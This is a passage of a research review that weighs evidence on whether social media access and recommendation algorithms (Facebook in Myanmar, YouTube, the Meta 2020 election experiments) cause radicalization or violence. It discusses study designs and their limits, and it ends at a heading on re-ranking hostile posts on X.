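In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov, Ruben Enikolopov and Maria Petrova found that the effect of VKontakte, a large Russian social network, on hate crime depended on how much nationalism already existed locally. An average effect for all of Russia could therefore overstate the effect in some places and understate it in others.

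Older media show a similar pattern. According to Danning, Maja Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic radio broadcasts in Nazi Germany led to more denunciations of Jews in areas with a history of antisemitism, but fewer where antisemitism had been weak. In the United States, Jason Chan and colleagues found that broadband increased racial hate crimes only in areas with higher levels of racism. In Rwanda, Yanagizawa-Drott found that the radio station RTLM had less effect where more household heads had some primary education, and less effect on violence by individuals where Tutsis made up a larger share of the population.

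These results fit the idea that media cause violence in combination with other conditions. That idea is one answer to the objection that Denmark also had Facebook but no genocide. However, researchers can divide a country by income, education, politics or other traits, and some groups will show an effect by chance. A difference between groups is more convincing when researchers predicted it or when several independent studies find it. The agreement among the studies of Germany, Russia and the United States therefore supports the idea, although they measured prior hostility in different ways.

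### Mobile coverage and shutdowns in Myanmar

Mobile networks spread across Myanmar over a few years, so some areas got online before others. Research on mobile coverage elsewhere has had conflicting results. Danning cites studies that linked coverage with more organized violence in Africa but with fewer attacks on the government and foreign troops in Iraq. Phones can help rebels organize, but they can also help people inform on them.

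Bergren and Bailard (2017), in *Information and Communication Technology and Ethnic Conflict in Myanmar*, compared phone coverage in different ethnic groups' territories with those groups' violence against the state, before and after phones became affordable. They found only marginal support for the idea that phones increased violence. More often, greater coverage was associated with less violence.

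This is weak evidence about the violence against the Rohingya, because Bergren and Bailard studied minorities fighting the government, whereas in 2017 the army attacked a minority with help from local civilians. Their statistical model also assumes that any unmeasured differences between the groups are unrelated to coverage. That is a strong assumption in Myanmar, where some of the largest armed groups control remote borderlands that are hard to cover.

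*When Facebook Is the Internet* (Tähtinen, 2024) examines social media access and conflict in Myanmar. Most people there go online by phone, often through the Facebook app, so Tähtinen used mobile coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook. The study found no overall link between access and the probability or intensity of conflict. The one exception was suggestive evidence that access slightly raised the probability of conflict in the Rohingya crisis.

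This study comes close to the comparison of townships that would help settle Facebook's role in Rakhine State. The exception is what one would expect if Facebook worsens violence where hostility is already strong, but the evidence is fragile. Tähtinen's 2021 version reported that Facebook access reduced conflict on average, but by 2024 the paper reported no average effect. Companies also build towers where they expect customers and where their engineers are safe, so coverage is less random than radio reception in Rwanda, which depended on where hills blocked the signal. Databases may also record more of the violence in places with phones, which would make coverage appear to increase violence even if it did not. Like any comparison of places within Myanmar, the study would also miss any effect Facebook had on the generals who ordered the campaign.

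The military later did the opposite, shutting off mobile data across the country in March 2021, six weeks after its coup. In *Technology of liberation or control?*, Fertig mapped mobile signals with the same kind of terrain model that Yanagizawa-Drott had used for radio. Because townships that had hardly been online lost little access, he compared changes in better- and worse-connected townships, using records of political events and more than 17 million Facebook posts.

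Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half after the shutdown, and protests fell by about a quarter. For every additional 10,000 people with internet access in a township, posts fell another 2–3% and protests another 8–9%. Fertig found no corresponding effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. Later shutdowns still reduced Facebook activity more in well-connected places but no longer had a significant effect on protests. By then the military was arresting people for political posts, and many users seem to have stopped writing about politics.

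The main threat to this design is that the army may have used more force in the best-connected cities in the same weeks. That would also have reduced protests there, and the drop would look like an effect of the shutdown. But more force should also have increased attacks on civilians in those cities, and Fertig found no such increase, which counts against this explanation.

Fertig's result fits the view that soldiers under orders do not need Facebook to commit violence. But it is weak evidence about the years before 2017, because a few weeks without internet does not undo attitudes formed over several years. Also, much of the public was using Facebook to oppose the army in 2021, whereas many users were cheering it on in 2017.

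### Access is not ranking

Nearly all of these studies measure the effect of access to a medium or its content, not the effect of a ranking rule. RTLM had no ranking system, and everyone who tuned in at the same moment heard the same words. The German outages cut off all of Facebook at once, so they can't isolate the effect of its ranking. Even if more Facebook or Twitter use leads to more violence, the ranking rule could have a large effect, no effect, or even a protective one.

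The closest exception is a study of Germany's NetzDG law, since repealed, which required large platforms to remove illegal content quickly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that the law reduced hate crimes against refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Because people kept their access to Facebook, this is better evidence than outages provide that changing how a company runs its platform can affect violence. The study did not test whether ranking the remaining posts differently would also have reduced hate crimes.

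The table shows how the source of variation determines which claim a study can test. The last two rows describe studies that someone could do with the right data.

| Source of variation | What changes | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Hills in Rwanda | Whether people can hear RTLM | The station's broadcasts increased violence |
| Outages in Germany | Whether Facebook or the internet works | The platform's presence increases violence |
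| Twitter's early users | How many people in a county use Twitter | The platform's presence increases violence |
| NetzDG | How quickly illegal posts come down | Weak moderation increases violence |
| Facebook turning off chaining in Myanmar | Whether a suggested video plays automatically | The video recommender increases violence |
| A new feed algorithm launched in stages | The order of posts | The ranking rule increases violence |

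Facebook's decision to turn off chaining in Myanmar in 2020 is promising because people kept their accounts, their friends and the ability to search for videos. With the company's records, researchers could compare places where people had watched many chained videos with places where they had watched few. But Facebook acted because it had found a problem, so the timing was not random, and it may have taken other precautions at the same time.

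A staggered launch would be better. Suppose a company introduces a new ranking rule in half of a country's districts and, for engineering reasons, leaves the rest on the old rule for another year. Each half had 800 attacks in the year before the launch. In the year after, the half with the new rule has 1,000 attacks and the other half has 900. If attacks would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both halves, the new rule accounts for 100 of the 200 additional attacks in the districts that received it. Its attributable fraction there is 100/1,000, or 10%.

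This works only if the company doesn't choose the early districts because they are unusually calm or tense, and doesn't change its moderation there at the same time. Researchers would also need records of what people saw, to confirm that the new rule changed it. Switching whole districts would capture many of the effects that pass from one user to another, which an experiment on scattered individuals would miss. But some effects would still cross district borders. If a rumor that spread under the new rule started riots in neighboring districts still on the old one, the comparison would understate the new rule's harm.

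Random variation would also make the estimate of 100 inconclusive. Even if every attack were independent, chance would typically move the estimate by about 60 in either direction, and if attacks came in clusters, as riots do, the uncertainty would be greater. The invented totals are close to Germany's, where there were 3,335 attacks in two years, or about 830 a year in each half of the country. A well-designed study lasting a year could therefore easily fail to detect a ranking rule that caused a tenth of the attacks in a country of that size.

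## What YouTube recommends and what people watch

Researchers can study ranking more closely on YouTube than through radio signals or internet outages, because anyone can open a video and record what the site recommends beside it. They have collected millions of these recommendations, and the viewing records of hundreds of thousands of people, to test the claim that YouTube leads viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones.

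### Where the claim came from

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the claim famous in March 2018, when she wrote in The New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century." She thought its algorithm had learned that people are drawn to videos more extreme than the ones they started with. According to *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, a skeptical post on the blog Noahpinion, she admitted that evidence was hard to find. She cited a program by Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, which searched YouTube for "Trump" or "Clinton" and recorded the recommendations that followed. They tended to favor whichever candidate the program had searched for, which shows that they were one-sided but not that they grew more extreme.

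Personal stories did more to spread the idea. In 2018 the Daily Beast called YouTube's algorithm a "far-right radicalization factory" and published accounts from people who said it had radicalized them. The next year Kevin Roose of The New York Times described a story he had heard many times, in which an aimless young man visits YouTube for distraction and far-right creators win him over. Reason (2022), a libertarian magazine that considers the coverage alarmist, quotes Roose adding that some of these men find the videos by accident and others seek them out.

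Such testimony can show that videos mattered to a particular person. But journalists rarely interview people who watched the same videos and lost interest, and a viewer may not remember whether a video came from a recommendation, a search or a friend. YouTube's statement that recommendations produce 70% of watch time made these accounts more believable, although that figure covers music and cooking as well as politics.

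The claim is true only if YouTube recommends more extreme videos than a person is already watching, and the person watches them, would not have found them otherwise, and changes their beliefs as a result. Most studies test only one or two of these conditions, which explains much of their disagreement.

### Audits of the recommendations

In an audit, researchers systematically test a system from outside by feeding it inputs and recording what it returns. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) combined an audit with an analysis of 72 million comments. It sorted political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of podcasters and academics who discussed subjects such as race and IQ, and its largest channel was Joe Rogan's. "Alt-lite" creators flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and "alt-right"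 creators promoted them openly.

The comments show people moving toward the alt-right. Among people who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos in 2017, and whom the researchers could still track, about 12% (more than 60,000 people) commented on an alt-right video the following year. The rate was less than half as high among people who had commented only on large media channels. About 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had started out commenting only on the milder groups' videos.

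This is good evidence that many people reached the alt-right channels through the milder ones, but it does not explain why. Rogan's main channel had about a billion views and the most popular alt-right channel had 62 million, so somebody who liked both from the start would probably have come across Rogan first. Comments also don't show how the commenter reached the video.

To test the recommender, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who clicks on five of them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel, the simulated viewer reached an alt-right video about 0.05% of the time. This is an overestimate, because the simulation left out recommendations to videos outside the study, which were more than three quarters of the total. YouTube also recommended whole channels at the time, and five clicks through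 those led to an alt-right channel about 4% of the time. The paper therefore has much stronger evidence that people migrated than that video recommendations caused them to.

Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, however, concluded that YouTube steered people away from radical content and toward mainstream news, after recording what it recommended to an anonymous viewer of nearly 800 political channels. McCann, in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, objects that they tested only what a newcomer sees. YouTube's engineers have described a system that relies on each person's viewing history, so an anonymous test leaves out the feature most likely to lead someone to more radical content. Ledwich and Zaitsev had already argued that YouTube was unlikely to apply very different criteria to people with accounts, but later tests by Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that logged-in and logged-out browsing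 produce different recommendations.

McCann's objection is sound, but it applies equally to the simulated walks of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, who acknowledged that they had not accounted for personalization. The anonymous results were also not entirely reassuring. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) reports that 16% of the pathways Ledwich and Zaitsev recorded led from moderate channels to extreme ones, more of them on the left than on the right.

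### Audits with trained sock puppets

A sock puppet is an automated account or browser that imitates a user. To account for personalization, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds apiece, from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded its homepage and had it follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

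YouTube adapted to the training. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right puppets, and very left-wing for 58% of the very-left ones. But following the recommendations barely made the videos more extreme. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average score of the videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right puppets, and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones.

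The researchers also checked the recommendations against a list of 4,150 "problematic" channels. Those channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, then became less common. Yet 36% of puppets came across at least one. A small share of recommendations can reach many viewers because each viewer gets many recommendations. If each of 20 recommendations has a 2% chance of coming from a listed channel, about a third of viewers will get at least one from the list.

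How worrying this is depends on the list of problematic channels, which includes socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web alongside QAnon and white nationalists. A sock-puppet account that was shown a Joe Rogan clip could count as having encountered a problematic channel. The extremity scale measures whether the people who shared a video on Twitter follow left-wing or right-wing politicians and commentators, so an unremarkable speech that only conservatives share scores as very right-wing.

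The conclusions also changed between versions. The 2022 preprint, based on the same 100,000 puppets, stated that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content." The 2023 journal article found no meaningful increase in ideological extremity. The measured shifts were small in both, at most 0.06 on the two-point scale in the preprint and 0.04 in the article.

Puppets that had watched equal amounts of very left-wing and very right-wing video received homepages that leaned heavily to the right. *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a blog post about recent research, describes something similar in a study of 1,639 real YouTube users who stayed logged in to their own accounts in late 2020. Half chose videos freely, and half had to follow a rule such as always clicking the second recommendation. Among the rule-followers, the differences between liberals and conservatives largely disappeared,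 and over time everyone tended to see moderately conservative videos. The recommendations became narrower, but the researchers found no progression toward extremes. A lean to the right could arise because YouTube has more conservative videos, or because those videos get more engagement.

*Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender, but the six had very different findings. One showed that extremist videos could be two clicks away from videos made to counter extremism, but not that anyone followed that path. Another was an early report from a study of real viewers, and the study's final version gave recommendations a secondary role.

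### Records of what people watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. It found that about 335,000 Americans watched something from a far-right channel in an average month. The group who mainly watched such channels for their news was tiny and did not grow, but far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019.

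The records do not include what YouTube recommended, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of its influence, including how people reached each video. People reached 36% of far-right videos from another YouTube video, 8% from the YouTube homepage, which also consists largely of recommendations, and 41% from other websites. They reached slightly more left-leaning videos, 40%, from another YouTube video. Recommendations could therefore explain somewhat under half of far-right viewing, or a little more if some people who seemed to come from other sites had YouTube playing in a background tab.

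If recommendations drew people toward the far right, far-right videos should also become more common as a session went on. In sessions of 20 videos or more, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. Far-right viewers were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right news on other sites, which suggests that they already had a taste for far-right content when they came to YouTube.

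The session test would catch a drift over one afternoon but not over a year. To study longer periods, the researchers tracked people who mostly watched "anti-woke" channels, a category that overlaps with the Intellectual Dark Web. About 2% of them moved to the far-right group from one month to the next, fewer than moved to the left, center or right. Even so, if each person had an independent 2% chance every month, about a fifth of them would spend at least one month in the far-right group within a year. The true share is probably lower, since the same few people may have moved back and forth.

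In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded both what YouTube recommended and what people watched. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that saved a copy of each YouTube page they opened. About 15% watched a video from an "alternative" channel, such as Joe Rogan's or Steven Crowder's, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

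People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of extremist views. Viewers also tended to have expressed hostility toward women or Black people in a survey two years earlier. In the researchers' model, a person with the lowest score for hostile sexism would spend less than half a minute a week on alternative channels, compared with more than six hours for a person with the highest score.

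To count "rabbit holes," Chen and colleagues applied four conditions, one after another.

| Condition added | Participants who met it | Share of all video visits |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 7.3% | 0.17% |
| It came from a more extreme type of channel than the previous video | 5.4% | 0.07% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 4.7% | 0.02% |
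| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 3.0% | 0.01% |

Only 1% of participants, the equivalent of about a dozen people, reached an extremist channel this way. But more than 250 million Americans use YouTube, so the same rate would mean 2.5 million people in five months. A dozen people are too few for a precise estimate, and most of those 2.5 million might watch one video and never return.

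Recommendations also mattered more for newcomers than the overall figures suggest. People with no extremist subscriptions accounted for only 15% of views of extremist videos, but 51% of the times someone followed a recommendation to one. Their views of these videos were several times more likely than subscribers' views to have come from a recommendation. This fits a pattern in which recommendations seldom lead people to extremist channels, but are one of the main ways people first find them.

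The number of rabbit holes a study finds depends on how it defines them. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, told Angwin of the news site The Markup that her team used a threshold based on the most extreme 5% of content at each end of the political spectrum. Chen and colleagues used experts' lists of channels. A person who gradually watched angrier videos on mainstream channels might not count under either definition.

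### The audience's own demand

The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips offer a rival explanation, which Haroon and colleagues summarize. On their account, an audience for extreme politics already existed, and YouTube gave creators a way to reach it and a financial incentive to do so. They see the recommender as only one of the ways viewers found the videos they wanted.

This explains why far-right viewers also read far-right websites and why so many arrive at the videos from elsewhere. It also fits research that Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite, which found that users of the right-wing social network Parler got their conspiracy theories from other sites after it shut down.

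But demand is harder to separate from supply than this suggests. Someone with vague resentments may not know that he wants videos about them until somebody makes them and YouTube hosts them for free. Chen and colleagues used surveys of sexism and racism from late 2018, when many participants had already been watching YouTube for years. And if the demand account is right, it shifts attention from YouTube's ranking to its decisions about what to host and whom to pay. Ballard (2023) argues this in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem*, and adds that dangerous videos spread from YouTube to other platforms and messaging apps, particularly among people who do not speak English.

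In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) tried to find out whether creators lead or follow their audiences. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about issues such as abortion and immigration, asking whether they would support a group that broke the law or used violence for their side. They also obtained the participants' YouTube histories for the year between. People whose support for such groups had risen sharply watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language than people whose views had stayed about the same.

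They then tested whether angry language in new videos predicted angrier viewing a few days later, and the reverse. For the people who became more extreme, each predicted the other, which is consistent with creators and audiences influencing each other. But both could also be responding to the news. The channels this group favored were mostly news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox, and anger rose everywhere around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

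The measure of radicalization is also weak. Each person answered questions about two issues, and the researchers used whichever score had risen more, so people who answered a little carelessly would tend to look as if they had radicalized. Only 52 people in the extreme group had enough viewing history to study. The project is valuable because it measured support for violence, which most YouTube research does not, but it didn't record what YouTube had recommended and can't establish that the videos changed anyone's mind.

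### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined audits, which show what happens when a viewer follows YouTube's recommendations, with records of what people chose to watch. They built bots that first copied a real person's viewing and then stopped copying it.

They began with a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing was recorded from October 2021 to December 2022, and selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 came from people who watched centrist news and 93 from heavy viewers of far-right channels, a type that made up only about 1% of all histories. For each history, four bots logged in to separate Google accounts and watched the person's first 60 videos in order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.

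One bot, the control, went on to watch the same next 60 videos as the real person. The other three ignored the person's choices. The second always clicked the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers gave every video a partisan score based on its channel, with zero as neutral and positive numbers on the right, and calculated:

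*user's preference = score of what the control bot watched − score of what the rule-following bot watched*

Suppose a man's own next 60 videos average 0.20, and the bot that follows the top recommendation averages 0.12. His preference is then +0.08, which means he chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have picked for him. If the bot had averaged 0.25, his preference would be −0.05, and following the top recommendations would have taken him further right than his own choices did.

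The gap was positive for all three rules: 0.029 for the top recommendation, 0.016 for random sidebar picks and 0.047 for random homepage picks, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. Following recommendations therefore led to less partisan viewing on average, and homepage picks were the most moderate. The gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos, and it did not change as the bots went further along their paths. The bots differed little for centrist viewers.

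These results held up in several checks. Far-left viewers showed the same pattern, as did the 17 heaviest far-right histories when the bots also subscribed to each person's three favorite channels. The researchers had found earlier that people who watched several far-right videos in a row tended to watch more of them later. After such a binge, real people watched more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations, which suggests that the people's own tastes had changed, rather than that the recommender had overreacted to the binge.

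A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user starts watching different videos. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after the bots had watched 90 centrist ones. When the bots began with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the sidebar adjusted just as fast, but the homepage took longer.

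So a person who loses interest in the far right can leave it behind fairly quickly if, like the bots, they never click on an old favorite when it appears on the homepage. Someone trying to quit might click, and each click would make similar recommendations more likely.

### What the bots cannot measure

The control bot copies the viewing of a person who used YouTube with recommendations on, so it doesn't show what that person would have watched without them. A man might see 20 recommendations beside every video, one of them far-right, and always click that one. Everything he watches would be far-right, compared with only 5% of what a bot picking at random would watch. The calculation attributes the whole difference to his preference. But if he would have found only half as many of these videos by searching, the recommender has doubled his far-right viewing, and both his taste and the recommendations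 are but-for causes of the increase.

The method tests only whether following YouTube's recommendations leads to more partisan viewing than choosing for oneself. The results are evidence against the idea that autoplay leads passive viewers to the far right. They are less informative about curious viewers who pick the most extreme video from every set of recommendations, as people in the personal stories often do.

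Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the tastes the bots copied. If YouTube introduced somebody to far-right channels in 2017, their history from 2022 will show a committed viewer, and the method will count that commitment as preference. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports experiments on a YouTube-like site, makes the same point about viewing records. Subscribing to a channel shows demand, but recommendations may have first exposed the person to it.

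Ordinary viewers who end up watching extreme videos matter most for the radicalization claim, but the experiment included only 32 centrist histories. If one centrist history in a hundred led the recommender to the far right, a random sample of 32 would contain no such history 72% of the time. Averages can also hide rare recommendations, since 59 neutral videos and one recruitment video have a moderate average score.

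The bots also have no beliefs, so they can't be used to measure persuasion. Even a perfect measurement of what people watch would not show whether the videos persuaded them, or whether anyone who was persuaded became violent. A recommender that leads most extremists to watch more moderate videos could still introduce a few future attackers to the ideas that motivated them, and none of these studies would detect it.

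The evidence is also limited because the panel covered desktop computers but not phones, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that the speed made much difference but could not rule it out.

### The change of 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning those that came close to breaking its rules. In June it reported that watch time from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation had fallen by 50%. In December it reported a 70% fall in watch time of this content from recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel that posted it. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company had checked these figures against people's behavior.

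Most of the best data come from after the change, so they cannot clear the system that Tufekci and Roose were writing about.

| Evidence | Period it covers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Comments collected by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Up to 2018 | Where people commented, but not how they got there |
| Viewing records of Hosseinmardi and colleagues | 2016–2019 | What people watched, but not what YouTube recommended |
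| Simulated walks by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | May–July 2019 | Recommendations to anonymous viewers |
| Browser extension of Chen and colleagues | July–December 2020 | Both recommendations and viewing |
| Counterfactual bots of Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Histories from 2021–2022, bots run in early 2023 | Recommendations to copies of real viewers |

A study of viewing in 2020 could find few rabbit holes even if there had once been many. Chen and colleagues suggest that the people most open to extreme videos may have found them before 2019 and subscribed, which would leave few newcomers to observe.

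YouTube's own figures, which the company presented as a success, imply that the old system amplified borderline videos compared with the new one. If the change cut the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos by 50%, the old recommendations had produced twice as much of that viewing time. A 70% cut would mean they had produced more than three times as much.

The effect on total viewing of borderline videos would have been smaller, because people also reached them in other ways. In 2016–2019, 44% of views of far-right videos came from other YouTube videos and the homepage. If recommendations had accounted for the same share of borderline viewing, halving the viewing that came from them would have reduced the total by 22%, or by less if some viewers went looking for the videos instead. This is only a rough guide, because borderline and far-right videos are different categories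 and the 44% figure measures views, not viewing time.

Other evidence on the old system is suggestive. Several years before the press took up the subject, O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues (2015), in *Down the (White) Rabbit Hole*, studied the extreme-right videos that YouTube recommended to some users. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, tracked recommendations over time. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2020 study's simulated walks could still reach conspiracy videos, but such recommendations became less common over the period studied. This decline supports YouTube's claim that it changed its system, and so the suspicion that the old one had a problem.

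The viewing records from 2016 to 2019, the years of the alarming stories, are the best evidence against those stories. They show no drift toward the far right within sessions and no growth in the number of dedicated far-right viewers. The old recommender therefore probably did not radicalize a large share of its audience, but it could still have introduced tens of thousands of people to extremist channels without visibly changing those averages. Hosseinmardi and colleagues think it is impossible to recreate the old YouTube, so a better answer would have to come from records the company kept.

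### Shorts, TikTok and other languages

Studies using several different methods have found that, among Americans watching on computers since 2019, YouTube's recommendations seldom lead people from ordinary videos to extremist ones, and that most people who watch extremist videos seek them out. We can be much less confident that this is true in other countries. On Facebook in Myanmar, the Wirathu video that spread through chaining got a far larger share of its views from recommendations than far-right videos did in the American YouTube records.

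The results may not carry over to short videos either. A person watching YouTube on a computer chooses from a page of recommendations, and can also subscribe, search or follow a link. On TikTok's main feed or YouTube Shorts, the next video starts when the viewer swipes. Viewers still influence the feed by watching or skipping, but they can't pick the most extreme video from a menu, so the ranking system decides more of what they see.

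Figures about such feeds still need a baseline. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that 78% of political recommendations on TikTok in Germany featured content linked to the AfD, a far-right party. Whether TikTok amplified the party depends on how much of the available political video was linked to the AfD. If that share was 70%, the recommendations raised it by a factor of only 1.1, but if it was 20%, they raised it almost fourfold.

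## Experiments that change people's feeds

Researchers who want to know whether feeds change people's minds have to study real users, because bots have no beliefs. They randomly assign users to different feeds, which removes confounding, and question them afterward. Most of these trials concern American politics, and they measure attitudes rather than violence.

### The 2020 election experiments

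In 2020 Meta and a group of outside academics ran several experiments around the US presidential election. Three of them changed what people saw on Facebook for three months from late September. Each included about 23,000 users.

Andrew Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), gave some Facebook users a feed in reverse chronological order and ran the same test on about 21,000 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. These users were no less polarized than the control group, either on political issues or in their dislike of the other party's supporters (affective polarization).

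A second experiment removed every reshared post from people's feeds. Participants saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but their polarization did not detectably change. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that their support for political violence, the outcome in these trials closest to mass harm, did not detectably change either.

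The third experiment tested the idea of echo chambers. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, pushed down everything in users' feeds from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts fell from 54% of what people saw to 36%, or from about 143 views a day to 92. People became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained.

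The researchers measured effects on eight political attitudes in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers ordinarily vary. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD on any of the eight. They also checked 272 effects within subgroups, such as strong ideologues and people with little political knowledge, and none was statistically significant.

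These precise results count against the claim that Facebook's ranking was polarizing the average American from month to month. They are weaker evidence about longer periods. Most participants had used Facebook for years, and three months of a different feed may not undo what they had already absorbed. As Iyer notes, participants with a chronological feed also still saw posts by friends whose own feeds were ranked, so the algorithm could go on influencing them indirectly.

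### Emergency changes during the experiment

The control group was supposed to represent Facebook's normal feed, but its feed was unusual for part of the experiment. After the election, Facebook introduced temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues count 63 such changes to the feed and point out that Guess and colleagues had not reported them (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024).

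Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Some of that difference came from emergency measures that the company later withdrew, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

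For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 59. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% for the whole experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78 (59/0.76), still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The measures would have had to cut untrustworthy posts by more than 41% to reverse the result. They probably had less effect than this rough calculation assumes, because they were not in force for the whole three months. But a surge of false stories after the election may have hidden part of their effect, and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

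The original team replied in a letter that *Science* published with the criticism, according to Courthouse News. They had already warned in their article that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a fair defense of the experiment, which still compared two feeds that real people had, but it does not help readers who took the result to describe Facebook in ordinary times. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

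The argument has since widened to whether Meta had too much control over the research. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, deny that the academics let Meta control how they coded variables. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

The measures are less of a problem for the other two experiments, because both the treatment and control groups used the altered algorithm. Those comparisons remain valid, but they measure the effects of removing reshares or like-minded sources from a feed that Facebook was already trying to calm.

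### Paying people to leave

Another way to test a platform is to pay people to stop using it. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to deactivate for one week, so that both groups went through the same procedure.

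Leaving Facebook reduced people's political participation by 0.167 SD, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Their knowledge of recent news fell by about 0.1 SD, but there were signs that they were less likely to believe false stories. Affective polarization fell by 0.031 SD, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD on issue polarization and on whether people considered the election legitimate.

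An earlier American trial, before the 2018 midterm elections, found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving one platform makes less difference during a presidential election because every other medium is full of politics. They also asked about different issues than the earlier trial did. A trial during the 2022 French presidential election, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found, like the American trials, that people who leave Facebook feel slightly better and know less about the news.

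Evidence from countries with recent ethnic conflict is more relevant to mass violence, but there is little of it. In *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (2021), Nejla Asimovic and colleagues had several hundred people in Bosnia and Herzegovina either leave Facebook or keep using it during the week in July 2019 when the country commemorated the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left thought worse of other ethnic groups than those who stayed, although the researchers had expected leaving to improve people's views. The effect seemed to come from people who lived among their own ethnic group and may have had few places besides Facebook to meet people from other groups. When the researchers repeated the trial in Cyprus, they found no clear overall effect.

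The Bosnian result is a reason not to assume that less Facebook always means less hostility. It is weak evidence about a country where an army is using the platform to attack a minority. The experiment also lasted only a week, and the people who left Facebook still lived among others who had stayed on it.

All deactivation trials test the effect of using the platform rather than of its ranking. The American trial did not remove the whole platform, because participants could still use Messenger and WhatsApp. Messaging services like these carried the chain messages before the 2017 mob attacks in Myanmar.

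### Re-ranking hostile posts on X

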